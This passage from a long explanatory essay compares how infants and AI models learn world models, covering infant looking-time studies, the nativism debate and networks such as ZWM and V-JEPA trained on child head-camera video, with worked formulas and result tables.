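This is the best evidence that a brain can have expectations about hidden objects without having learned them from experience. It is weaker evidence about people, because chicks walk and feed themselves within days of hatching and so need a working picture of the world much sooner than human babies do. Chicks also have plenty to learn. In other experiments from the same laboratory, they learned to recognise an object from new angles only if they had seen it move smoothly.

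People who gain their sight late provide some human evidence. Project Prakash, founded by Pawan Sinha of MIT, treats children in India who were born with cataracts. In 2011 his team reported on five patients aged 8 to 17. Soon after surgery, they could match objects by sight, but could hardly match an object they saw with one they had just felt. Those tested again improved greatly within days. So people apparently have to learn how sight and touch correspond, though they can learn it quickly.

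In an earlier study, three newly sighted people saw too many objects in still pictures, often treating patches of different brightness as separate things. They did much better when the objects moved, as did Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds. In 2015 the team found that nine children saw two classic illusions of length almost immediately after surgery, so the illusions are unlikely to come from years of looking at rooms and roads. These patients differ from newborns, though, because years without clear vision may have damaged abilities they were born with, and because they had spent those years handling objects.

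In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens could learn to guide their movements by sight just from looking. They raised ten pairs in darkness, except for three hours a day on a small carousel inside a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so the two saw much the same thing. After about 30 hours of this, the walking kittens put out their paws when lowered towards a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither, but recovered within about two days of moving freely in the light.

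Kittens therefore needed to see the effects of their own actions, not just watch, to learn to guide their movements by sight. This counts against a plan to train robots on recorded video alone. But the experiment tested control of the body, not whether the passenger kittens knew that objects persist or fall, so they may have had a fair model of the world without knowing how to move in it.

### The empiricist reply

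Empiricists, who think babies learn most of what they know, reply that looking times have simpler explanations. Babies often prefer new things, but if they have not finished taking something in, they may prefer to keep looking at it. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put this into a formula. After habituation to the full swing with no box, looking times should be:

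impossible event = L − S + B + P

possible event = L + S + B − P

L is the baby's baseline looking time, S is the effect of a change in the swing, B is the effect of the box's arrival, and P is the effect of the event being impossible. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2P − 2S. If the baby still prefers the familiar swing, S is negative, so even a baby that knows nothing about hidden boxes (P = 0) could look longer at the impossible event.

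To separate the two effects, Bogartz and colleagues habituated each of 36 babies to one of three events, then tested each baby on four events. They found that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times without P. In a second experiment, babies who had seen the first event fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing.

This is a serious challenge to the drawbridge result, but it doesn't fit Baillargeon's control condition very well. With no box, the formula still predicts a preference for the full swing, yet her four-and-a-half-month-olds looked at it for 15.1 seconds and at the short swing for 16.2. The familiarity explanation works only if the box changes which swing babies prefer. That is possible, since the box gives them more to take in, but it is an extra assumption.

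*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 babies aged 3 to 12 months. On average, babies looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a much smaller effect than in the drawbridge experiments. They looked 1.7 seconds longer at expected events that merely looked new. Habituation affected the response to novelty but not to unexpected events, so surprise is probably more than a response to novelty. One test for missing negative results found signs of them and another did not, so the true effect may be even smaller.

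Measures other than looking time often give different results. Pupils widen with surprise, and *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* found this response to violations involving hidden objects only in the 18-month-olds. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) also found no clear pupil response at 9 to 10 months. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, secretly swapped an object in front of six-month-olds. Looking time did not differ between the secret swap and an ordinary change of object, but the babies did more "social looking" after the secret swap. They may have had expectations that looking time was too crude to reveal.

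Claims about babies' social knowledge have held up less well. In a well-known 2007 experiment, nearly all the babies preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. Many laboratories later repeated the experiment, and *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) reported that 49.34% of babies chose the helper, no better than chance. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combined studies using several methods and did find a 64% preference for kind characters, but larger studies found smaller effects. These results are a reason for caution about core knowledge in general, though the evidence about objects doesn't depend on them.

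The empiricists' best argument may be that a four-month-old has already been awake for roughly a thousand hours and has seen its own hands pass in front of things many times. Baillargeon herself left open whether babies are born believing that objects persist or born able to learn it from a few observations.

### The genomic bottleneck

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, point out that "innate" can refer to learning machinery or to content, such as the concept of an object. The size of the genome limits how much a baby can inherit of either, as Kurzweil also noticed.

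The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated that limit in a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times more than the human genome could hold even if genes did nothing else, since its capacity is only about 6 × 10⁹ bits.

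A small animal's genome has room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing them takes some 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain compact rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" takes only a few words to state and can wire up any number of neurons.

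Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it helps explain why inherited structure is useful in situations an animal's ancestors never met, because a rule short enough to fit in the genome has to be general. In his view, most animal behaviour comes from circuits that evolution shaped and learning adjusts. He and his colleagues later imitated this bottleneck in artificial networks by compressing trained networks by several orders of magnitude and generating new ones from the compressed descriptions. Some of the new networks worked nearly as well as the originals before any training.

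The genome is too small to hold a detailed catalogue of the world, but babies could still inherit an expectation that objects persist. Nobody knows how many bits of the genome this would take, because nobody knows how genes would build such an expectation into a brain.

### What to build into a machine

Alan Turing raised the same question for machines in 1950, in the paper that introduced his test. He suggested programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. But he expected to try many child machines and keep the best. He thought this process would resemble evolution but be faster, because the experimenter could think about what to change. He also noted that opinions differed on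 how complicated the first child machine should be.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued that machines need the "start-up software" children have, including intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. In one of their examples, a DeepMind system practised the Atari game *Frostbite* for about 924 hours and still played much worse than a person who had practised for two. Lake and his colleagues deliberately left open whether children inherit the start-up software or learn it very early. The answer matters less to engineers than to psychologists, since engineers could build the software into a machine either way.

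Gary Marcus wants AI researchers to build representations of objects, places and causes into their systems. In a 2018 paper he examined AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go and that many people described as starting from nothing. Its designers had given it the rules of each game and a method for searching through possible moves. Marcus concluded that its success was poor evidence that learning can start from a blank slate.

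Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reached the opposite conclusion in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but each time simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook it. Sutton would build in only general methods for finding structure, because he thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down. DeepMind's MuZero, released later that year, is a good example of this approach. It learned its own model of Go without being given the rules and matched AlphaZero, although it kept AlphaZero's search through possible moves.

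Image recognition suggests when each of them is right. Suppose a network turns a picture of 100 by 100 dots into a map of edges the same size. If every dot can affect every point on the map, the network has 100 million numbers to learn. A convolutional network, the design LeCun made famous, is built on the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears, so it can slide one detector of 5 by 5 dots across the picture and learn only 25 numbers. Rodney Brooks cited this design in his reply to Sutton as an example of people building in something important.

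In 2020 Google researchers tested the vision transformer, a design with less of this structure. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, and better when trained on 300 million. Built-in structure helped when data was short but became a handicap when it was plentiful. Babies are short of data, so Marcus's side has the better account of them, but a company with enough robots and video might not be short of data.

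### A starting structure instead of a blank slate

The second premise of the case against Kurzweil requires a learner that starts with little. Animals probably don't fit that description, and chicks almost certainly don't. People at least inherit learning machinery that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. LeCun doesn't really insist on a blank slate either. The machine he proposed in 2022 has separate modules laid out by its designers and hard-wired drives comparable to pain and hunger.

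The critics can give up the idea that infants start as blank slates and keep most of their argument. They can say that AGI needs whatever a baby starts with, or a substitute for it, and that nobody knows how to build either. Psychologists can describe some of what babies expect, such as that objects move along unbroken paths, but these descriptions don't specify a mechanism, and building one that works on raw video is much of the original problem.

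Engineers could also let a network learn the structure through training. After watching a vast amount of video, the network might learn a new task from as little experience as a child needs. On this view, the long first stage of training corresponds to evolution, so it is unfair to compare all of the machine's data with a single childhood. The amount of data that today's methods need would then be weaker evidence against them.

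## Experiments that train networks on what a child sees

To test LeCun's claim that babies learn by watching, researchers can record what a child sees, train a network on the recording and check what the network can do. After training on 132 hours of video from one child, a network at Stanford could follow moving points, judge which of two points was farther away and find the outlines of objects, often about as well as systems that had learned from human labels. Other networks trained on similar video could not tell possible events from impossible ones, and learned very little about what words mean. The tests measured different abilities, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

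### Recording what a child sees

Most of the early work used SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children who each wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, count 472 hours, 194 from a child known as S, 141 from A and 137 from Y.

A newer set, BabyView, had 868 hours of recordings from 34 children, aged five months to five years, in the release that most of the recent experiments used. Families made most of the recordings at home, and about 100 hours came from three- to five-year-olds at a preschool. The BabyView camera records better sound than earlier ones and has a taller field of view, so an object that somebody is talking about is more likely to be in the picture, as *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*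 (2025) explains. A 2026 release has 2,701 hours from 51 children.

The recordings are still small samples. The longest SAYCam record of one child covers little more than 1% of a four-year-old's waking hours. The recordings also leave out touch, and a head camera shows where the child's head is pointing, which may not be where the eyes are looking.

### First results with SAYCam

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) tested how much a general-purpose learning method could learn from SAYCam's pictures without the sound. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on one child's recordings as moving video. (Brenden Lake, who had argued that machines need children's "start-up software", was one of the group.) The networks could then learn to recognise types of action from a few labelled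 examples. They could also fill in missing stretches of video, and they represented objects more accurately than networks trained on the same recordings as separate pictures.

Also in 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and others added words. They used 61 hours of one SAYCam child's video and paired each picture with what somebody was saying at the time. Their network gives every picture and every utterance a position in a shared space, and training pulls true pairs together and pushes false pairs apart. If s is the similarity between a picture and an utterance, the network's probability for the right utterance is, leaving out a scaling factor:

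P(right utterance) = e^s(right) ÷ sum of e^s over all the utterances on offer

With a similarity of 2 for the right utterance and 0 for each of three wrong ones, this comes to 7.4 ÷ 10.4, or 71%. Training raises that number across many thousands of pairs. If a ball is often in view when somebody says "ball", the network learns similar representations for the word and the sight.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures to choose from. It did better than chance, even with photographs of objects from outside the recordings. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake trained separate networks on each of the three children's recordings and found that all the networks learned links between words and objects.

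This was good evidence that a child's surroundings contain enough regularity to learn some nouns. It is barely relevant to world models, though, because a network can link the word "ball" to round things without predicting where a ball will go.

### The Zero-shot World Model

Aw and colleagues, at Stanford, tested prediction more directly with their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), which they released in April 2026. They trained it on pairs of video frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. The network gets all of the first frame, f₁. The researchers cut the second frame, f₂, into 1,024 small squares, or patches, and give the network a random 10% of them. From this it must predict the whole second frame:

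f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)

Ψ is the network and f̂₂ is its prediction. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared error ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖², without human labels.

Suppose a child pushes a red cup across a table. The first frame shows what the cup looks like but not where it is going. A few red patches in the second frame, 20 pixels further right, show the movement but little of the cup. The network has to combine the two to predict the rest of the second frame. In a test on YouTube clips, showing the network ten of the 1,024 patches reduced its error by 65% compared with showing it none, and showing it 10% of the patches reduced the error by 90%.

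After training, the researchers get answers out of the network by making a small change to its input and seeing how the prediction changes:

x′ = perturb(x)

change = compare(Ψ(x), Ψ(x′))

answer = aggregate(change)

To find out where a point has moved, the researchers paint a small white dot on it in the first frame. They run the network once with the dot and once without, and subtract one prediction from the other. The network predicts that the point has moved to where the difference is largest. If the dot was at column 100 and the largest difference is at column 112 in the same row, the predicted movement is 12 pixels to the right.

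The researchers use the same dot to measure depth. They give the network two frames taken at the same instant by a left and a right camera. A near point shifts more between the two frames than a far one, so the researchers compare how far the dot moves at each point. The network had trained only on successive frames of video, never on pairs like these.

To find the outline of an object such as a cup, the researchers take a patch of it and place it about 30 pixels away in a second frame that is otherwise hidden. The network then predicts the rest of the scene. If it has learned that cups move in one piece, it predicts that the whole cup shifts and the table stays put. The researchers mark every pixel that moved, repeat this in eight directions and combine the results. They also keep the corners of the picture in place, because otherwise the network might treat the nudge as a camera movement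 and shift everything.

Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds relied on the same cue, shared movement, when they viewed the rod behind the block. ZWM can apply this cue to a still picture by predicting a hypothetical movement.

### How well it does

The researchers trained two versions of ZWM on BabyView, one with 170 million parameters and one with 1 billion. They compared both versions with systems trained on human labels or simulated scenes, and with two leading self-supervised models, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, which they also trained on BabyView. DINOv3 learns from single images. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, learns by predicting a compressed representation of the hidden parts of a video.

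| Task | ZWM (smaller / larger) | Label-trained systems | DINOv3 on BabyView | V-JEPA 2 on BabyView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point between two frames | 62% / 65% | 58% to 63% | 35% | 22% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 94% / 89% | 88% from one image, 100% from two | 73% | 68% |
| Outlining an object (overlap, from 0 to 1) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.51 and 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

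Overlap is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the area they cover together.

The motion result is the most impressive because it comes from difficult real-world videos, on which the best of the three label-trained models in the table scored 63%. One of those models, CoTracker3, is built to follow points through a whole video, and its score rises from 58% with two frames to 75% with all of them. The two-frame comparison therefore understates what label-trained systems can do in practice.

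In the depth test, ZWM had two views of each scene, while the system that scored 88% had only one. The label-trained system with two views made no mistakes. The test had only 103 pairs of points, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

ZWM's lead is smallest on outlines. DINOv3, trained on the same child video, scored 0.48 with a simple method of grouping similar patches. With sharper images, it scored 0.52 and beat ZWM.

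The researchers also built a test of everyday physics from 100 pairs of pictures. In each pair, a hand acts on one or two objects on a table, for example by pushing one into another or pulling away the thing that another is resting on. The network gets the first picture and the hand's position in the second, and must predict the rest of the second picture. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second picture than to the first. The larger ZWM was right 95% of the time.

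That is a low bar, since a network can clear it by moving the right object roughly the right way. The researchers therefore added a finer score:

score = distance from start ÷ (distance from start + distance from true outcome)

A prediction of no change scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The larger ZWM averaged 0.85 when scored on how things moved. It did best on objects moving in one piece (0.93) and worst on stacks whose bottom object moved (0.74). So it has learned a good deal about contact and support, but its predictions are not precise.

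### One child and 132 hours

In a stricter test, Aw and colleagues trained a network on 132 hours of video from one child aged 9 to 30 months. That is less than two weeks of waking life, mostly in the same rooms with the same people. On most tasks, the network did about as well as the one trained on video from all 34 children.

They then trained another network on the same child's video in a single pass and in chronological order, shuffling clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Engineers usually shuffle training data because neural networks often forget earlier material when the data arrives in order. This network still did about as well as the others.

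Training the larger ZWM also took little computation, at 1,536 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 manages at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the run used no more than about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A baby takes roughly three months to be awake for 868 hours, and in that time its brain performs about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed. A baby's brain does much more than watch, but the network learned these few visual skills with no more data or computation than a baby has.

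### What the masking contributes

Hiding most of the second frame and none of the first matters a lot. The researchers trained other versions of the smaller ZWM on the same video and with the same network size, but showed them equal shares of both frames.

| What the network saw in training | Following a point | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first frame, 10% of the second | 62% | 94% | 0.50 |
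| 10% of each | 54% | 72% | 0.48 |
| 55% of each | 48% | 74% | 0.21 |

A network that gets 55% of each frame receives as many patches in total as the standard version. But it can fill in many of the gaps from neighbouring patches in the same frame, so it has less need to learn how one frame became the other.

The method of extracting answers from the network also raises its scores. When the researchers dropped the dots and nudges and looked instead for the most similar patch in the other frame, the standard network's scores fell to 53% for motion, 87% for depth and 0.42 for outlines.

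More varied video also helps, though not enormously. A ZWM of the same size scored 62% on motion when trained on BabyView and 71% when trained on about 7,000 hours of mixed video, which is eight times as much footage and far more varied. For this skill at least, the small change in method from the worst masking to the best made a bigger difference, improving the score by 14 points.

### What the researchers built in

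ZWM is "zero-shot" in the sense that it gets no examples of a task, though the researchers do give it instructions. They wrote the procedures for dots, nudges and thresholds, and decided that things that move together should count as one object.

They acknowledge this, and describe ZWM as a form of nativism in which the architecture, the learning rule and the procedures for getting answers are innate, while everything the network knows about the world comes from experience. They suggest that similar procedures could have evolved in the brain, since they are short enough to be encoded in a genome. Nobody has found such circuits, but the proposal is broadly consistent with infant studies.

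The result doesn't clearly support either core knowledge or blank-slate learning. ZWM has no built-in concept of a solid object, which counts against the stronger versions of core knowledge. But it is given the trick of nudging a patch, which a pure blank-slate learner would have to discover for itself.

### What ZWM can't do

ZWM works with two frames less than half a second apart, so it has no memory. When the ball in the earlier example has been behind its screen for one second, both frames show only a screen and a floor. The input contains no evidence of the ball, so the network can't pass the test that five-month-olds seem to pass.

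Aw and colleagues decided against testing object permanence. They argue that such tests mostly measure memory, so it would be unclear whether a network that failed had forgotten the object or misunderstood the physics. The decision is sensible for their experiment, but the omission matters to the dispute about AGI because keeping track of hidden things is a large part of what a world model is for.

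The predictions also blur when the future is uncertain, because of the squared error. Suppose a pixel will turn out white (1) or black (0) with equal probability, and the network predicts g. Its expected error is:

½(1 − g)² + ½g²

The expected error is smallest at g = ½, which is grey. Predicting white or black would double it, from 0.25 to 0.5. If a ball might roll left or right, the network therefore predicts a faint smudge in both places, and the problem gets worse the further ahead it predicts. The researchers say they are building a version that handles more frames and predicts a range of outcomes.

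ZWM also does not learn what objects are. It can outline a cup, but it cannot name it or identify it as something people drink from.

### A failure with similar video

Four months before ZWM appeared, Su and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained the original V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, a set of paired videos in which one shows a possible event and the other an impossible one. A model gets a pair right if its average prediction error is larger for the impossible video. Guessing would score 50%.

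| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video, 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54% |
| People | | 96% |

Su and colleagues put their training data at 0.01% of what the largest model had, but their own figures give about 0.03% (472 ÷ 1,730,000). The difference doesn't affect their argument that visual data alone may not be enough, since neither more video nor more childlike video seems to help. They suggest adding information about the child's own movements. BabyView makes that partly possible because its camera also records acceleration.

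The experiment is only weak evidence against child video in particular, because no model passed. Even the largest model, trained on the equivalent of more than 400 years of a child's waking hours, scored barely above chance. Either these training methods don't produce the right expectations, or the test doesn't detect them.

Su and colleagues may also have stopped training too early. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) worked out from the released network that it had trained on about 260 hours' worth of clips in total, little more than half of one pass through SAYCam.

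### Why the two results differ

Aw and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2 on their own physics test, which makes it possible to compare the two studies.

| Model and training video | Two-picture physics test | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ZWM, child video | 95% | Not tested |
| V-JEPA models, child video | 37% | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2, internet video | 91% to 96% | 52% |

V-JEPA 2 trained on internet video does very well on the two-picture test but no better than chance on IntPhys 2, so the tests must measure different things. In the two-picture test, everything relevant is in view, the hand's final position is given, and the outcome is a fraction of a second away. In IntPhys 2, objects go behind other objects, the camera may move, and a model has to remember what was there.

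The choice of test can't explain everything, because V-JEPA 2 trained on the same 868 hours of BabyView as ZWM and took the same two-picture test, but scored 37%. It had learned something useful from the child's video, since a simple classifier on top of it could sort YouTube clips into 400 kinds of action with 54% accuracy. On the two-picture test, though, it mostly predicted that nothing would change. Aw and colleagues had to score V-JEPA 2 on its compressed representations instead of on pixels, so its score is not strictly comparable with ZWM's. Still, the same scoring gave 91% to 96% to the versions of V-JEPA 2 trained on internet video.

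So ZWM's way of learning seems to suit the shaky, blurred and repetitive video from children's head cameras better than V-JEPA's does. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity with recordings from the higher visual areas of human and monkey brains. Training on BabyView instead of the usual video made the match 10% worse for V-JEPA 2 and about 2% worse for ZWM.

This is awkward for LeCun, who favours predicting a compressed representation, because a method that predicts pixels has so far done better on the kind of data he emphasises, what a child sees. But this is one small-scale comparison, and ZWM has not been used for the longer predictions where he thinks predicting pixels is a waste of effort.

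### Surprise in the wrong place

IntPhys 2 depends on measuring a model's surprise. Xu and Cai suspected that the usual measure was poor because it averages prediction error over the whole picture, while an impossible event may occupy only a small part of the picture, such as the spot where a ball should have been.

They marked where and when each impossible event became visible, and compared the surprise there with the surprise overall. In both cases:

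surprise = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

One pair of videos scored +0.069 at the marked spot and −0.017 overall. The model's surprise was higher for the impossible event itself, but the pair would count as an error under the usual measure. V-JEPA divides each picture into 196 patches, so if the event covered five of them, an average of only −0.019 on the other 191 would be enough to reverse the result.

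Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView and saved copies as training went on. They tested an early copy on 150 pairs from a collection called Physical Concepts:

| | Right at the marked spot | Wrong at the marked spot |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| Wrong overall | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

At one early stage of training, the two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. By the end, they agreed about 89% of the time, and accuracy was still close to 50%.

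Better measurement therefore doesn't raise V-JEPA's score above chance. Even the early copy was right on only 66 of the 150 pairs overall and 71 at the marked spot, both slightly worse than guessing. This model had also trained on the equivalent of about 1,500 hours of clips, nearly six times as much as Su and colleagues' model, so short training can't be the only reason for their result.

Local measurement can also show that a model has learned less than its score suggests. By the usual measure, Su and colleagues' SAYCam model was right about 80% of the time on whether objects follow continuous paths. At the marked spots it was right only 54% of the time, so most of its apparent skill came from differences elsewhere in the picture. Anyone who reports that a video model has learned some piece of physics should probably check where its errors are.

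### Learning words from the same recordings

The best BabyLM entries do well when trained on about as many words as a child encounters, but they learn only from text. Learning what the words refer to has proved much harder.

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of network on BabyView's pictures and speech and tested them on matching words and sentences to pictures. The networks scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The same two designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs.

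The obvious explanation is that captions describe their pictures, while most of what parents say doesn't describe what the child is seeing. A parent might say "shall we go and see Grandma?" while the child is looking at a shoe. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving the wrong captions to an increasing share of their photographs. The better of the two designs scored 66.5% with no wrong captions, 64.6% with half wrong, 61.2% with three-quarters wrong and 48.8% with all wrong.

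Scores fall surprisingly slowly as the share of wrong captions rises. A network trained on captions that were wrong three times out of four still did much better than one trained on BabyView. Poor matching between words and pictures therefore seems unlikely to be the whole problem, and the pictures themselves may be hard to learn from.

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, separated the two difficulties. They used 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children and a test like Vong's, in which a network matches a word to one of four pictures and chance is 25%. In one set of networks, the image-processing part had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet, and only the links between words and pictures were learned from BabyView. The best of these scored 81.6%. Networks whose image-processing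 part also learned from BabyView scored far lower, though still above chance.

So the speech around a child carries enough information for a learner that already sees well to learn common nouns. Very little of that speech is needed. Frank and colleagues used an AI system to sort the recordings, and it classified only about 10% of utterances as referring to something in view. Training on that 10% alone raised the best score to 88.8%.

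Children also learn words on a different schedule. A one-year-old has had more hours of experience than any of these networks but understands few of the test words. Over the next year the child's vocabulary grows very quickly, whereas the networks improve gradually from the start. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports the same contrast for models that learn from text. Perhaps a baby spends its first year learning to see and to make sense of what people do, and words come easily after that. The networks would then be trying to learn all of this at once, from less data.

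Pictures didn't help with language either. The better of Lin and colleagues' text networks scored 72.9% on grammar and 71.8% on meaning when trained on BabyView's transcripts alone, and 71.8% and 71.0% when trained with the pictures as well. Guessing would score 50%. If children can learn from so few words because they experience the world, as LeCun's view suggests, current methods for combining sight and speech don't capture that benefit.

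### How far a child's video goes

With the right training method and some hand-written procedures, a network can learn from a few hundred hours of video of what a child sees how things move over half a second, how far away they are and roughly where one object ends and the next begins. An infant has most of these abilities within its first year. The claim that no present method learns as a child does therefore needs qualifying, although before 2026 it was reasonable to think that no network could learn these abilities from such poor footage.

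Nobody has yet shown that a network can learn object permanence, predict several seconds ahead, or learn words using vision also learned from the child, from child video alone. The experiments don't rule this out either, since the largest record of one child that any of them used covers a tiny part of a childhood. Cameras also don't record what a cup weighs or how hard the child pushed it, which may matter a good deal if infants resemble Held and Hein's kittens.

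Training the smaller version of ZWM took 32 chips for eleven hours, which is within reach of many university laboratories. We can't tell from ZWM when the rest will follow, but if what is missing is another idea about how to learn from video, a lot of people could try one.

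## Large video models and robots

The networks in the last section trained on at most a few thousand hours of video from children's head cameras. The largest video models have trained on a million hours or more, and robots can supply the touch and action that video lacks. So far the extra footage has helped less than one might expect. These models predict well enough to guide a robot arm through simple jobs, but they are still much worse than people at noticing that a hidden object has vanished or passed through a wall.

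### Generating the next frames

A video generator learns to turn random noise into footage. Many current generators use a method called flow matching. *InternW0* (2026), which describes a robot model from the Shanghai team that proposed the definition of world models given earlier, sets out the method in two lines:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τε

target = ε − x₀

Here x₀ is the real video, ε is random noise of the same size, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise to mix in. The network gets the noisy mixture, the value of τ and the earlier frames. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the target, which is the direction from the real video to the noise.

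Suppose one pixel of the real video has brightness 0.8, the noise at that pixel is −0.4, and τ is 0.5. The mixture is 0.2 and the target is −1.2. If the network outputs −1.2, subtracting half of that from 0.2 recovers the true brightness, 0.8. To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

This avoids the grey smudge that the Zero-shot World Model produces when a ball might roll either left or right. The generator's first steps also move towards an average of the two futures, but the noise shifts the picture slightly towards one of them. The next step shifts it further that way, and the finished video shows one ball. Different noise may make the ball roll the other way.

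Most video generators first compress each frame with a separate network, so "predicting pixels" describes them only loosely. But that network has learned to rebuild the whole picture from the compressed version, so it has to keep details such as the grain of floorboards. LeCun objects to keeping such details.

A video generator becomes a world model in the full sense when it also takes actions as input. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates 24 frames a second while a user moves around in a scene, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes.

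Realistic-looking video can still show incorrect physics. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, gave a generator called MAGI-1 three seconds of video from each of 198 scenes and had it produce 16 versions of the next five seconds. They scored each version by how well its movement matched what really happened. A typical version scored 50 out of 100, and the best of the 16 averaged 73. The generator can therefore often predict more accurately than it usually does, but a robot acting on its predictions needs a way to tell which version to trust.

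### Predicting a compressed future

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each frame into a short list of numbers (a code), and a predictor uses the current code to guess a later one:

z = encoder(frame)

ẑ_next = predictor(z, action)

Training reduces the squared distance ‖ẑ_next − z_next‖². This objective doesn't require the network to redraw the frame, so the encoder can leave out the floorboards if they don't help to predict anything.

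The encoder can also ignore everything else. If it gives every frame the same code, such as a list of zeros, and the predictor always outputs that code, the error is zero even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A pixel generator can't collapse in this way because its designers fix the target in advance, while a JEPA produces its own target.

Meta's V-JEPA models avoid collapse with a second copy of the encoder. They hide part of a video and predict the code that this copy gives the hidden part. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's weights, and training never adjusts them directly. This works in practice, but theorists do not fully understand why.

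Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replaced the second copy with a penalty:

loss = ‖ẑ_next − z_next‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(Z)

Z is the encoder's batch of codes, each 192 numbers long. SIGReg measures how far the batch is from a round cloud of points that follows a bell curve in every direction. It picks 1,024 random directions, projects all the codes onto each one, and statistically tests whether the projections form a bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts every code at a single point, so the projections form a spike in every direction and the penalty is large. Spreading the codes out lowers the penalty, and the prediction term rewards spreading them in ways that help predict the next frame.

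LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. In tests on four simulated control tasks, it beat two rival latent models at pushing a block into place and moving a two-jointed arm, but one rival did slightly better with a cube in three dimensions. LeWorldModel did worst on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that so little changes in that world that its frames can't naturally fill a 192-dimensional cloud, and forcing them to do so may scramble the codes.

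LeCun co-wrote the LeWorldModel paper with four others, but it gives his affiliation as New York University, and none of the five lists AMI Labs. V-JEPA came from Meta. These results are therefore evidence about the approach AMI Labs is pursuing, but they provide little evidence about what the company itself has built.

### V-JEPA's success with impossible videos

The best early evidence that a network learns some physics from latent prediction came from Meta. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) compared V-JEPA's prediction errors on paired possible and impossible events. Su and colleagues later used the same kind of surprise test with child video.

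V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, a set of simple animations in which objects vanish, change shape or jump. It got 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other collections. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that also take in video did little better than untrained networks.

Scores varied a good deal between concepts. The table compares a smaller V-JEPA with untrained networks of the same kind.

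| Concept | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist (IntPhys) | 86% | 51% |
| Hidden objects still exist (GRASP) | 71% | 54% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 98% | 58% |
| Moving objects keep moving (GRASP) | 62% | 54% |

The researchers found no reliable gain on solidity, collisions or constancy of colour. The untrained networks sometimes scored above 50%, so some pairs must have differed in ways unrelated to physics.

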